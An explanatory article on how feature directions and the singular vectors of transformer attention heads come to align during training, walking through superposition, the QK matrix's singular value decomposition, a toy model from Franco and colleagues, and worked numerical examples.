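# How features and attention-head singular directions form during transformer training

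## Background: feature directions, attention heads and singular vectors

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, represents each piece of text (a token) as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, a vector in D-dimensional space. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head scores pairs of tokens, and the higher the score, the more information passes from one token to the other. The scoring rule depends on the head's weights, which training adjusts in many small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

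An attention head's weights determine its singular vectors, which can be computed without running the model. Feature directions are the directions in the model's activations that represent concepts such as "this token is a name". The two definitions don't require these directions to coincide, yet several studies of trained models suggest that they often do. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask why. They find it surprising that any singular vector matches a feature, and more surprising that several do, because a head's singular vectors are orthogonal to one another, so several features can each match one only if those features are nearly orthogonal too.

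### Activations as sums of features

A feature direction is a vector in activation space whose presence in a token's activation stands for one concept or property. Franco and colleagues also ask that it have some function in the model, which rules out directions that an observer can read but the network never uses. If w₁, …, w_N are the feature directions and fᵢ is the strength of feature i in a token, the activation is the weighted sum

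r = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N.

The idea that activations have this additive form is the linear representation hypothesis. Much evidence supports it, though some features seem to need a small subspace rather than a single direction.

A space of D dimensions has at most D mutually orthogonal directions. A network can store more than D features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of any other feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it.

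In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

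Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the inner product with its own direction is 1, but the inner product with a neighbour's direction is 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. If the neighbour is also present at strength 1, both readings are 1.31. A nonlinear step after the readout can remove small false readings, and rare features seldom occur together, which is why the interference is worth accepting when features are sparse.

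Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical bound. For N unit-length directions in D dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, come to at least N(N − D)/D. For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, and a regular pentagon attains it. In high dimensions the bound requires much less overlap per pair, since the number of almost-orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

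### How a head scores a pair of tokens

Take a query token with activation r, which is the one that receives information, and a key token with activation s. The head multiplies r by a weight matrix W_Q and s by a weight matrix W_K. This gives two shorter vectors of H numbers each, where H is the head dimension, and the score is their inner product:

(W_Q r)ᵀ(W_K s) = rᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K s = rᵀΩs.

The product Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK matrix. The softmax then turns the scores of all the keys into positive attention weights that sum to one.

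The score depends on W_Q and W_K only through Ω, as *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) notes, citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Multiplying W_Q by Aᵀ and W_K by A⁻¹, for any invertible H × H matrix A, leaves Ω unchanged because the two changes cancel in the product. The individual query and key coordinates are therefore arbitrary, but Ω and the directions extracted from it are not, which is why Pan and colleagues take those directions seriously.

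Real heads can be slightly more complicated than the formula. Many add constant bias terms. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) includes these in Ω by appending a 1 to every activation and adding a row and a column to Ω. Some models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. Neither the bias terms nor the rotation changes the argument here.

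### The singular value decomposition

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, Ω = UΣVᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the left singular vectors: they have unit length and are orthogonal to one another. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the right singular vectors, with the same properties. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Written out, the score becomes

rᵀΩs = Σₖ (rᵀuₖ) σₖ (vₖᵀs).

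Each term is the query token's component along uₖ times the key token's component along vₖ, scaled by σₖ. A term is large only if the query token matches uₖ and the key token matches vₖ. Since Ω passes through H dimensions, at most H singular values are above zero. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, D is 768 and H is 64, so each head has at most 64 pairs with nonzero singular values.

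A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Let Ω have first row (1.2, 0.4) and second row (1.1, 1.2). Its singular values are 2 and 0.5, with

- u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (0.8, 0.6),
- u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and v₂ = (0.6, −0.8).

| Query r | Key s | Term k = 1 | Term k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 1.20 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 2.00 |
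| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.5 × 1 = 0 | 0.00 |

In the top row, the tokens lie along the coordinate axes, and both pairs of singular vectors contribute to the score. In the middle row, the tokens lie along u₁ and v₁, so only that pair contributes. In the bottom row, the query aligns with a vector from one pair and the key with a vector from the other, so the score is zero.

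All three rows use the same Ω. It does not determine the directions of the tokens' features, and a network whose features lay along the axes could also use this head. More generally, Elhage and colleagues note that a model computes exactly the same thing if one applies an invertible linear map to its word embeddings and the inverse map to the weights that read them. Suppose that a head's features match its singular vectors perfectly, and that the activation space is then sheared so that two orthogonal query features end up 45° apart. A compensating change to Ω keeps every attention score the same. But the new left singular vectors are still orthogonal and the two features are not, so the features can no longer both match singular vectors. (This extension to singular vectors is an inference from the remark and appears in neither paper.) Two heads can therefore produce identical attention even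 if only one has features that match its singular vectors, so the scores alone cannot explain why training would produce the match.

### Measuring alignment

From here on, alignment means a high absolute cosine similarity between a feature direction and a singular vector of Ω. The singular vector is a left one for features in the query token and a right one for features in the key token. The cosine similarity of unit-length vectors is their inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones.

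Whether a cosine similarity counts as high depends on the dimension. The following estimates are standard geometry, not results from Franco and colleagues' paper. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in D dimensions sum to 1, so if all directions are equally likely, each averages 1/D. The cosine between this vector and any fixed unit vector therefore has a typical size of about 1/√D, which is 0.32 in ten dimensions and 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

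Searching many directions for the best match produces a higher cosine than comparing a single random pair. The largest of M roughly independent random cosines is about √(2 ln M / D) when D is large. The best match between one random direction and the 64 left singular vectors of a single GPT-2 small head should therefore be about 0.1, or about 0.15 if the search covers all 144 heads. Chance matches are much closer in small spaces. In ten dimensions, the best match between a random direction and ten orthogonal singular vectors averages around 0.6, so finding a cosine of that size by searching is not evidence that the directions are related. Franco and colleagues avoid this problem in the parameter sweeps of their small model by matching features to singular vectors in order of how strongly each feature pair should draw attention, rather than by best fit.

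These chance levels assume that directions are spread evenly over the space. Pan and colleagues found that activations in all the vision models they examined cluster around some directions, so even randomly chosen inputs tend to have a positive cosine. In such a model, two unrelated vectors can have a higher cosine than the chance level of 1/√D.

Features can also have high cosines with their singular vectors without being nearly orthogonal to each other. If two features each have a cosine of 0.9 with a different singular vector, each is about 26° away from its vector, and if both lean towards each other their mutual cosine can reach 0.78. At 0.99, the maximum falls to 0.28. So only very close alignment forces several features to be nearly orthogonal. In a wide network, orthogonality may be less surprising than alignment anyway, since a handful of random directions in 768 dimensions are already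 almost orthogonal. In ten dimensions they are not, so the features have to move during training to become orthogonal.

Alignment concerns a head's features of interest, meaning those whose presence changes what that head attends to. It does not require all features in the model to be orthogonal to each other, which superposition would rule out. Each head has its own singular vectors and may respond to different features. A left singular vector need not be orthogonal to the right singular vector it is paired with, so the query and key features of a pair can be similar or even the same.

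### What the decomposition leaves open

The decomposition does not fix the sign of a singular pair, because replacing uₖ and vₖ by −uₖ and −vₖ leaves their product unchanged. The sign that software returns depends on its algorithm, so the definition of alignment uses the absolute value. The relative sign still matters, because when a query feature and a key feature are both present, the singular pair raises the score if their cosines with uₖ and vₖ, respectively, have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ.

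If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique. When σ₁ = σ₂, rotating u₁ and u₂ within the plane they span, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, gives another valid decomposition of the same matrix. The matrix therefore determines the two planes but not the individual vectors within them. A head that responds equally strongly to two orthogonal feature pairs could fail a test that compares features with individual singular vectors, even though the planes contain those features exactly.

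Nearly equal singular values cause almost as much trouble, because a slight change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2.01 and 2.00 turns its singular vectors by about 32°. The same change to a matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 0.5 turns them by less than half a degree. Someone tracking a head through training may therefore see a singular vector appear to jump when the matrix has hardly changed. In such cases, it is safer to compare the planes, or larger subspaces, spanned by the vectors whose singular values are nearly equal.

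### The match in finished models

Several groups found evidence in trained models that singular vectors align with feature directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) traced communication between layers of language models to small subspaces defined by singular vectors. Pan and colleagues found interpretable pairs of singular vectors in vision transformers, such as one in which the lower part of a car attends to its wheels and upper part. Franco and Crovella found that a few of the 64 pairs, often just two or three, account for most of a head's score in GPT-2 small. None of these groups could compare a singular vector with an independently known feature direction, so their evidence for alignment is indirect. Franco and colleagues write that no earlier work had examined in detail why or when the alignment arises.

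## What a small model shows step by step

We don't know a language model's feature directions beforehand, so we can't tell what its singular vectors are approaching as they move during training. Franco and colleagues therefore trained a small network that stores its feature directions as the columns of a weight matrix, which let them compare features with singular vectors at every step. The network is the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, which produced the pentagon, with an attention head added.

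### The features and their reconstruction

An input to the network is a list f of N feature strengths. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. A present feature has a random strength between 0 and 1, and an absent one has strength 0. A matrix W with D rows and N columns turns the list into a token:

r = Wf.

This is the weighted sum of features from the background section in matrix form, and the columns of W are the feature directions w₁, …, w_N. From the token, the network computes an estimate of the original strengths:

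f′ = ReLU(Wᵀr + b).

The product Wᵀr holds the inner product of the token with each feature direction, b holds one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction loss is the squared error, L_recon = ‖f − f′‖². If the directions all had length 1 and were mutually orthogonal, Wᵀr would equal f, and the loss would be zero with b = 0. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the loss depends on how much interference remains after the ReLU. A negative constant in b cancels small false readings but also lowers the true ones.

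Elhage and colleagues weighted each feature's error by its importance. Franco and colleagues weighted all features' errors equally, so any difference between features in their runs comes from the head or from chance.

### The head and its targets

The head compares one query token r with m key tokens, the last of which is the query token itself. It computes a score rᵀΩs for each key s and applies the softmax to the m scores.

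Franco and colleagues chose by hand which features should attract attention. They filled a table with numbers Tᵢⱼ, where i stands for a feature in the query token and j for a feature in the key token. If f and g are the strengths in the query and the key, the target score is

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ fᵢ gⱼ.

A softmax over the target scores gives the target attention pattern. The attention loss, L_attn, is the cross-entropy between the head's pattern and the target pattern, and it is smallest when the two agree.

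Suppose that T₁₂ = 24 and every other entry is zero. If the query contains feature 1 at strength 0.5 and one of four keys contains feature 2 at strength 0.5, that key's target score is 24 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6. If the other three keys have a target score of 0, the first should receive 99% of the attention. With both strengths at 0.2, its target score is 0.96 and it should receive only 47%. (The numbers in this example are not from the paper.)

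The total loss is

L = L_recon + λL_attn,

where λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Training adjusts W, b, W_Q and W_K together. The feature directions in W affect both terms, because the head reads tokens that W has built, while Ω affects only the attention loss.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Number of features, N | 20 |
| Token dimension, D | 10 |
| Head dimension, H | 10 |
| Weight of the attention loss, λ | 4 |
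| Context length, m | 4 |
| Feature probability, p | 0.52 |

AdamW, a standard optimiser for transformers, uses gradients to update the weights. Its learning rate, which scales each update, starts at 0.001 and falls along a cosine curve. Each step uses 1,024 key tokens and 1,024/m query tokens, and runs last 10,000 to 80,000 steps, depending on how long the results take to settle.

With these defaults, the average token contains about ten of the twenty features. Only about one token in 100,000 contains exactly one feature, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. The head therefore almost never receives a feature on its own and has to respond to particular pairs of features within mixtures.

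### What the model leaves out

Much interpretability work already assumes that tokens are sums of features and that heads attend because of specific features. Franco and colleagues defend the model as a minimal version of these assumptions. It has one head and no further layers, and it does not use text. Its features occur independently and equally often, whereas words and concepts in real text come in clusters and differ enormously in frequency.

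The hand-set targets are probably the toy model's largest departure from a language model. A head in a language model has no target pattern. It copies information from the tokens it attends to, and training adjusts its attention only to the extent that this information helps predict the next token, whereas the toy head copies nothing. The toy head's target score is also a sum of products of one query strength and one key strength, the same form as the score a head computes, so the task suits the architecture unusually well. The model can therefore show what happens to features and singular vectors once training rewards a head for responding to certain pairs, but it can't show whether language training does this.

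The reconstruction loss is also artificial. Language model training has no explicit penalty for features that later layers cannot recover, although a similar pressure could arise if later layers need those features.

### No head, then one pair of interest

Without the head, the 20 features formed opposed pairs in 10 dimensions, one pair along each of ten orthogonal axes. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in their model over a wide range of sparsity.

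Opposed pairs work because of the ReLU. If w₂ = −w₁ and only feature 1 is present, the reading for feature 2 is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0, so there is no error. Errors occur when both features are present. For example, with b = 0, directions of length 1, and strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, the token contains only the difference, 0.5, along w₁, so the network recovers 0.5 and 0.

The arrangement is isotropic, meaning the features spread evenly over all directions and WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The arrangement also has the minimum total overlap that Shi and colleagues give, which is 20 for 20 unit-length directions in 10 dimensions.

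In the simplest run with an attention head, Franco and colleagues set T₁₂ = 1 and every other entry to zero, so the head should attend when feature 1 is in the query and feature 2 is in the key. This signal is faint even with both features at full strength, when a key competing with three others at score zero should get 48% of the attention, compared with 25% if attention were uniform. At strengths of 0.5, the key should get 30%.

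The faint signal was enough for Ω to develop one large singular value during training. Feature 1 aligned with the first left singular vector and feature 2 with the first right singular vector, and neither feature aligned with any other singular vector. Both also became orthogonal to the remaining 18 features.

The ten opposed pairs of the headless run could not have met this target exactly. If feature 3 pointed opposite to feature 1 with the same length, its score with feature 2 would be w₃ᵀΩw₂ = −w₁ᵀΩw₂, since the score is linear in the query. The target scores are 0 for this combination and 1 for features 1 and 2. So a feature of interest cannot keep an opposite partner without some attention error, whatever Ω is. (This argument, like the overlap figures below, is not in the paper.)

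Separating the two features from the rest left 18 features in the other eight dimensions. Eight orthogonal axes can hold 16 features as opposed pairs, which leaves two over. The minimum total overlap for 18 unit-length directions in eight dimensions is 22.5, compared with 20 in the headless run, so the extra interference is small when there is only one pair of interest.

Franco and colleagues report that the features as a whole are still approximately isotropic in this run. Their lengths must therefore differ, because with equal lengths the two features of interest would contribute much less to WWᵀ along their own directions than the crowded features contribute along theirs. Presumably the features of interest have become longer, or the others shorter. Cosine similarities don't reflect these changes because they ignore length.

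### Twenty pairs at once

A single aligned pair constrains the geometry very little. The larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, so 40 of the features mattered to the head. The targets fell in steps of 1, from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last.

All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs with higher targets took larger singular values, in exact order. The features of interest again became orthogonal to the others. Two random directions in 50 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.14, and the random starting weights don't favour any particular ordering of the pairs, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

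Here the other features had much less room. If each of the 40 features of interest takes its own dimension, the other 60 share the remaining ten. For unit-length directions, this raises the minimum total overlap from 100 to 300, by the same bound as before. The network could reduce this overlap by storing some of the 60 only weakly, as the model of Elhage and colleagues did when it left out unimportant features. Either way, the alignment mainly degrades how the network represents the features that the head ignores.

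### Four pairs followed through training

The end points show that both features and singular vectors can move to new positions, but not when they move. Franco and colleagues followed one run through 10,000 steps, with 20 features in ten dimensions. The four pairs of interest matched features 1 to 4 in the query with features 5 to 8 in the key, in order, and the targets again declined linearly from the first pair to the fourth. They compared each singular vector and each feature with itself at other steps to see when it changed direction, then compared features with singular vectors to see when the two aligned.

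Both the features and the singular vectors changed direction during the run, and by step 10,000 the features of all four pairs had aligned with their singular vectors. The pairs aligned one after another, starting with the one that had the highest target. Within a pair, the singular vector tended to move first and the feature afterwards. Franco and colleagues say only that this second pattern "appears" from a comparison of the curves, and it is less well supported than the first. The evidence for it is one detailed trajectory. Their robustness checks measure the cosine between a feature and its singular vector, which rises in the same way whichever of the two moves, so the checks don't show which moved first.

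Some of the early movement of the singular vectors could come from only small changes in Ω. The head's weights are random at the start, and several singular values can be close together. When they are, a small change in Ω can rotate individual singular vectors a long way, as in the near-tie example in the background section. The movement of the features can't have this cause, since features are columns of W and don't depend on a decomposition.

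The alignment also shows up in the head's scores. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so Franco and colleagues examined relative attention, which is the head's score for one key token minus its average score for the others. On inputs where the first pair was the only pair of interest, many singular pairs contributed to the relative attention early in training, but only one contributed much late in training. When several pairs of interest were present, each singular pair's contribution followed the product of the two feature strengths. On inputs with no pair of interest, the contributions were not concentrated in one singular pair, even late in training.

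### How far the result survives other settings

For the sweeps, Franco and colleagues fixed the four pairs' targets at 24, 21, 18 and 15 and varied one setting at a time from its default. They matched features to singular vectors in order of the targets, so a high cosine in these tests means the ordering also held.

| Setting varied | Range | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature probability, p | 1 to 0.02 | Fails at about 0.038 and below |
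| Weight of the attention loss, λ | Two orders of magnitude | Throughout |
| Number of features, N | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | Throughout |
| Head dimension, H | 10, 8, 6, 4 | Throughout |
| Context length, m | Several lengths | Throughout |
| Random seed | Five seeds | In all five |

Some of these tests are harder than others. At N = 10 there are as many features as dimensions, so all of them can be orthogonal. Suppose they are, with length 1, and the head reproduces its target scores exactly. Then Ω must equal

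24w₁w₅ᵀ + 21w₂w₆ᵀ + 18w₃w₇ᵀ + 15w₄w₈ᵀ,

which is already a singular value decomposition, with the features as singular vectors and the targets as singular values. (The paper doesn't spell out this case.) Alignment at N = 10 therefore follows almost automatically from orthogonal features and a well-trained head. The runs with 25 and 30 features say more, because there the features could not all be orthogonal, and the ones of interest became so anyway.

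The smallest head, with H = 4, is also a good test because it has exactly as many dimensions as there are pairs of interest, yet all four pairs still aligned.

The only failure came when features were rare, which Franco and colleagues explain by saying that the pairs then occur too seldom for training to optimise for them. In the same sweep, alignment arose earlier when features were more frequent. The following counts, which are not in the paper, show how often pairs occur. With the default context length, each step presents 1,024 combinations of a query and a key. A given pair of features occurs in about 277 of them at p = 0.52, 1.5 at p = 0.038 and 0.4 at p = 0.02.

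Even at 0.4 occurrences per step, the pair appears about 4,000 times over 10,000 steps. More likely, the pair contributes too little to the average loss compared with everything else, or the run ends too soon. If the run is too short, longer training would produce the alignment, but the sweep does not show which explanation is right. The difference matters for language models, where a feature such as a particular person's name occurs in far fewer than 4% of tokens but training runs are also vastly longer.

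### When position matters

Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which split the H numbers of each query and key vector into H/2 pairs, called bands. They rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each band. The score, which is the inner product of the rotated query and key, then depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the head in effect has a different Ω for every distance.

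Franco and colleagues trained a preliminary version of the toy model with this method and 16 positions. The head had five bands, which turned by 1.000, 0.398, 0.158, 0.063 and 0.025 radians per position. Three pairs of interest had ordinary targets of 24, 18 and 15. The fourth had a target that varied with the distance d between the tokens:

21 cos(0.398d).

This pair should raise the score by 21 when the two tokens are at the same position, have almost no effect at a distance of four, and lower the score by about 21 at a distance of eight.

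The three ordinary pairs aligned strongly with the singular vectors of Ω at distance zero, and the positional pair aligned as well. The features also separated by speed, with the ordinary features mostly in the three slowest bands and the two positional features in the band that turns by 0.398 radians per position.

The sorting makes sense because every band rotates at least slightly with position. In the slowest band, two tokens 15 positions apart differ by 0.38 radians, which reduces their score by only 7%, so a pair stored there hardly depends on position. In the positional pair's band, the same distance produces nearly a full turn.

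Franco and colleagues set the positional pair to vary at exactly the speed of one of the head's bands, which made this test easier because a single band could represent the pair. A pair that depends on distance in another way, such as mattering only when the tokens are adjacent, would need several bands combined. We don't know whether its features would still align with single singular vectors.

### More pairs than the head can hold

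In all the runs so far, the head had at least as many dimensions (H) as there were pairs of interest. When there are more pairs than H, the head cannot have a separate singular pair for each feature pair. Franco and colleagues reduced the head to H = 5, kept 20 features in 10 dimensions, and increased the number of pairs of interest from 5 to 10, with targets that declined by 1 from each pair to the next.

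If the features stayed orthogonal, the head might represent the five strongest pairs and drop the rest, because that would be the best least-squares fit to the targets for a matrix with five nonzero singular values. All the pairs could also mix across all five singular pairs, which would destroy the alignment.

In the network, each of the strongest pairs kept its own singular pair, while the features with the lowest targets all moved onto the singular pair with the smallest singular value. The pattern was the same in a larger version with 40 features in 20 dimensions, H = 10, and between 10 and 20 pairs of interest.

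The head cannot tell apart features that share a singular vector, and it can respond to a query feature from one pair together with a key feature from another. Take ten pairs and five singular pairs, and suppose that the pattern holds exactly. Four pairs have a singular pair each and six share the fifth. The head then responds to all 36 combinations of a query feature and a key feature from those six pairs, although only six of the combinations should affect the score. (The count is not in the paper.)

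Franco and colleagues point out that most singular vectors in these runs still correspond to single features, which helps someone who wants to know what a given singular vector represents. It is less helpful to someone who starts from a feature and looks for its singular vector, because 12 of the 20 features of interest in the example don't have one of their own.

A transformer has many heads, so pairs that would have to share a singular vector in one head could go to another head. The toy model has only one head, so it can't show whether training distributes pairs this way. Franco and colleagues leave the question open and note evidence that some singular vectors in real models are nearly identical across several heads.

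## Account one: the training losses divide the work

By the end of training, the small model's features of interest are orthogonal to one another, and each lies along a singular vector. Franco and colleagues hypothesise that the attention loss turns the singular vectors towards these features, while the reconstruction loss makes the features orthogonal. Several features can each match a singular vector only if the reconstruction loss also has this effect. The two processes need not conflict, because Ω can change as the features move and keep the attention scores the same.

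The case for the first half of the hypothesis is stronger than for the second. Once the features are orthogonal, alignment follows from fitting the attention targets. It is harder to show that the reconstruction loss makes them orthogonal, and the theorem Franco and colleagues offer doesn't establish it.

### The argument from discrimination

Franco and Crovella had already argued for something like the first half in their 2024 study of GPT-2 small. Suppose a head should give a high score when the query is x and the key is y. It could raise the score xᵀΩy without limit by making Ω larger, so the useful comparison is between matrices of the same size. Among matrices with one nonzero singular value whose squared entries sum to 1, the score is highest for

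D = (x/‖x‖)(y/‖y‖)ᵀ.

The left singular vector of D points along x and the right one along y. Allowing more nonzero singular values doesn't help, since D is also the best of all matrices whose squared entries sum to 1. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is not in the 2024 paper. So when the size of a head's weights is limited, the head does best on a single pair of vectors by dedicating one pair of singular vectors to it.

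A head that attends to several pairs also has to distinguish between them. Franco and Crovella argue that if the query vectors are mutually orthogonal and the key vectors are too, the head has "maximum discrimination power" when each pair has its own singular pair. A query from one pair and a key from another then score zero.

This argument assumes orthogonality and doesn't explain it. Franco and Crovella point to a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that the features in a correlated set may be almost orthogonal to one another, even if the whole model stores far too many features for all of them to be. But Franco and Crovella expected near-orthogonality to make each feature a combination of a few singular vectors, which is weaker than a one-to-one match. They saw this as an advantage because a head could then recognise more subspaces than it has dimensions. The one-to-one match in the later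 toy model is a stronger result than they predicted.

They also made an exception for heads that detect identical tokens. Such a head should give a high score whenever the query and key match, for any token, so nearly every direction matters. In GPT-2 small, they found that one such head in layer 3 spread its scores over many singular pairs, while a head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one.

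There is a second reason not to expect individual alignment in a matching head, though the paper doesn't give it. The simplest way to score matching tokens highly is to make Ω a multiple of the identity on the dimensions the head can use. All the singular values are then equal, so the individual singular vectors are arbitrary.

### How the attention loss turns the singular vectors

Franco and colleagues give an informal argument for the run with one pair of interest, feature 1 in the query and feature 2 in the key. The score for this pair is w₁ᵀΩw₂, the inner product of w₁ and Ωw₂. Raising this score tends to turn Ωw₂ towards w₁. Keeping the scores of other query features low makes Ωw₂ less likely to turn towards their directions.

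By the same reasoning, Ωᵀw₁ turns towards w₂. If both become exactly parallel, then multiplying w₂ by Ω gives a multiple of w₁, and multiplying that by Ωᵀ gives a multiple of w₂:

ΩᵀΩw₂ = αw₂.

A vector with this property is a right singular vector of Ω, and w₁ is the matching left one.

Raising one score and keeping the others low can require different directions. If w₁ overlaps with w₃ and Ωw₂ is parallel to w₁, feature 3 also receives a nonzero score. The head can bring that score to zero only by tilting Ωw₂ away from w₁. The amount of tilt depends on all the features, and Theorem 1 gives a formula for it.

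### What Theorem 1 proves

The theorem holds the features fixed and lets only Ω vary. It allows different features in the query and the key, so let x₁, …, x_N be the query features and y₁, …, y_N the key features, all of length 1. Each token is a sum of features, with each feature included at strength 1 with probability p. The pair of interest is x₁ and y₁. Two matrices describe how the features are spread over the space:

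Σ_X = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ and Σ_Y = y₁y₁ᵀ + … + y_N y_Nᵀ.

Ideally the head would give a score of 1 to the pair x₁, y₁ and 0 to every other combination. With more features than dimensions, usually no Ω can do this. Franco and colleagues write the requirements as a matrix equation and multiply both sides by the feature matrices, which gives an equation that can be solved:

Σ_X Ω Σ_Y = x₁y₁ᵀ.

The solution, scaled by a positive number α, is their target head:

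Ω_T = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ.

The vector Σ_X⁻¹x₁ is a detector for feature 1 that corrects for its overlap with the other features. Statisticians call this correction whitening.

Theorem 1 states that if a head learns from the attention patterns of Ω_T, the attention loss has a unique minimum at Ω = Ω_T. The trained matrix then has one nonzero singular value, its left singular vector u is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁, and its right singular vector v is proportional to Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. The proof has four steps:

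1. The cross-entropy is lowest when the head's attention pattern equals the target pattern on essentially every input.
2. Two softmax patterns are equal only if their scores differ by the same constant for every key. Subtracting the first key's score removes the constant, so rᵀ(Ω − Ω_T)(sⱼ − s₁) = 0 for every query r and every other key sⱼ.
3. Multiplying by r and by the key differences, then averaging over inputs, gives an equation of the form A(Ω − Ω_T)B = 0. Here A describes the spread of the queries and B the spread of the key differences.
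4. Both A and B are invertible if the features span the space and p is strictly between 0 and 1. So Ω − Ω_T must be zero.

The proof does not use the form of Ω_T, so if the target head were any other matrix, training would recover that matrix instead. The whitened singular vectors therefore come from how Franco and colleagues define the target. The theorem proves only that training on the target's attention patterns recovers the target.

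The definition is still reasonable. Ω_T with α = 1 is the least-squares fit to the ideal scores, counting every combination of features equally, and it produces those scores exactly whenever some Ω can. (Neither fact is in the paper.) In the toy model, however, the target patterns come from the feature strengths, not from another head. When no Ω can match them exactly, the trained head may differ from Ω_T. The theorem also doesn't describe how training reaches the minimum.

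Perfect alignment follows when the features are isotropic. Corollary 1 covers the case in which Σ_X = aI and Σ_Y = bI for positive numbers a and b. Multiplying by Σ_X⁻¹ then changes a vector's length but not its direction, so

Ω = (α/ab)x₁y₁ᵀ,

and the singular vectors point exactly along x₁ and y₁. The features don't have to be orthogonal for this. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, give Σ_X = 1.5I, so the detector for the first points exactly along it, even though its cosine with each of the others is −0.5. (The example is not from the paper.) Isotropy alone can therefore explain why one feature pair aligns, but not why several do.

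A separate run supports the claim that the attention loss is enough to align the singular vectors with the features. Franco and colleagues froze 20 features in an isotropic arrangement. The eight features of interest were orthogonal to one another and to the other 12, which formed six opposed pairs in the remaining two dimensions. They then trained only W_Q and W_K for 20,000 steps, with no reconstruction loss. The singular vectors aligned with the frozen features, and much of the alignment remained when the features were no longer isotropic. Because the orthogonality was built into the features, the run doesn't test how orthogonality arises.

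### Two features 60° apart

A small example shows how far overlap can pull singular vectors away from features. None of the calculations in this part are from the paper. Take two query features in the plane, 60° apart:

x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.866).

Then Σ_X has first row (1.25, 0.433) and second row (0.433, 0.75), and Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.577). If only the first pair is of interest, the left singular vector lies along (1, −0.577) by Theorem 1. This direction is orthogonal to x₂, so the head does not respond to feature 2, but it is 30° away from x₁ (cosine 0.866).

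Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X undoes the tilt and restores the feature exactly:

Σ_X(1, −0.577) = (1, 0).

In principle, this correction doesn't require knowing the features in advance. If the features occur independently and equally often at strength 1, as in the theorem, the covariance matrix of the query activations is p(1 − p)Σ_X, which one could estimate from the activations alone.

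With two pairs of interest the problem gets worse. Use the same two features in the query and the key, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, and set a target of 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Whitening both pairs gives

Ω = 2(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)ᵀ + (Σ_X⁻¹x₂)(Σ_X⁻¹x₂)ᵀ,

which has first row (2, −1.155) and second row (−1.155, 2). This head meets its targets exactly. It scores 2 when both tokens contain feature 1, 1 when both contain feature 2, and 0 when the features differ.

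Its singular values are 3.155 and 0.845, and its singular vectors lie along (1, −1) and (1, 1). Feature 1 has a cosine of 0.707 with both singular vectors, so it is halfway between them. Multiplying by Σ_X no longer fully corrects the misalignment, because it raises feature 1's cosine with the first vector to 0.93 but lowers feature 2's cosine with the second from 0.97 to 0.91.

Moving the features apart does fix the problem. In each row of the table below, Ω meets the same targets of 2 and 1 exactly.

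| Angle between features | Overlap (cosine) | Feature 1 with first singular vector | Feature 2 with second singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 85° | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The attention error is zero in every row, so the attention loss does not favour the last row over the first, but a loss that penalises overlap does. If such a loss pushes the features apart while Ω adjusts to keep the scores fixed, alignment improves with no increase in attention error. I think this is the strongest form of the division of labour between the losses.

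When the targets are closer together, the features have to be closer to orthogonal for the singular vectors to align closely with them. The toy model's parameter sweeps used targets of 24 and 21 for the two strongest pairs. At those values, if the two query features overlap by 0.05 and the two key features do too, the first singular vector turns about 20° away from its feature, which lowers the cosine to 0.94. An overlap of 0.05 means the features are 87° apart, which is near enough to orthogonal for most purposes but not for very close alignment here.

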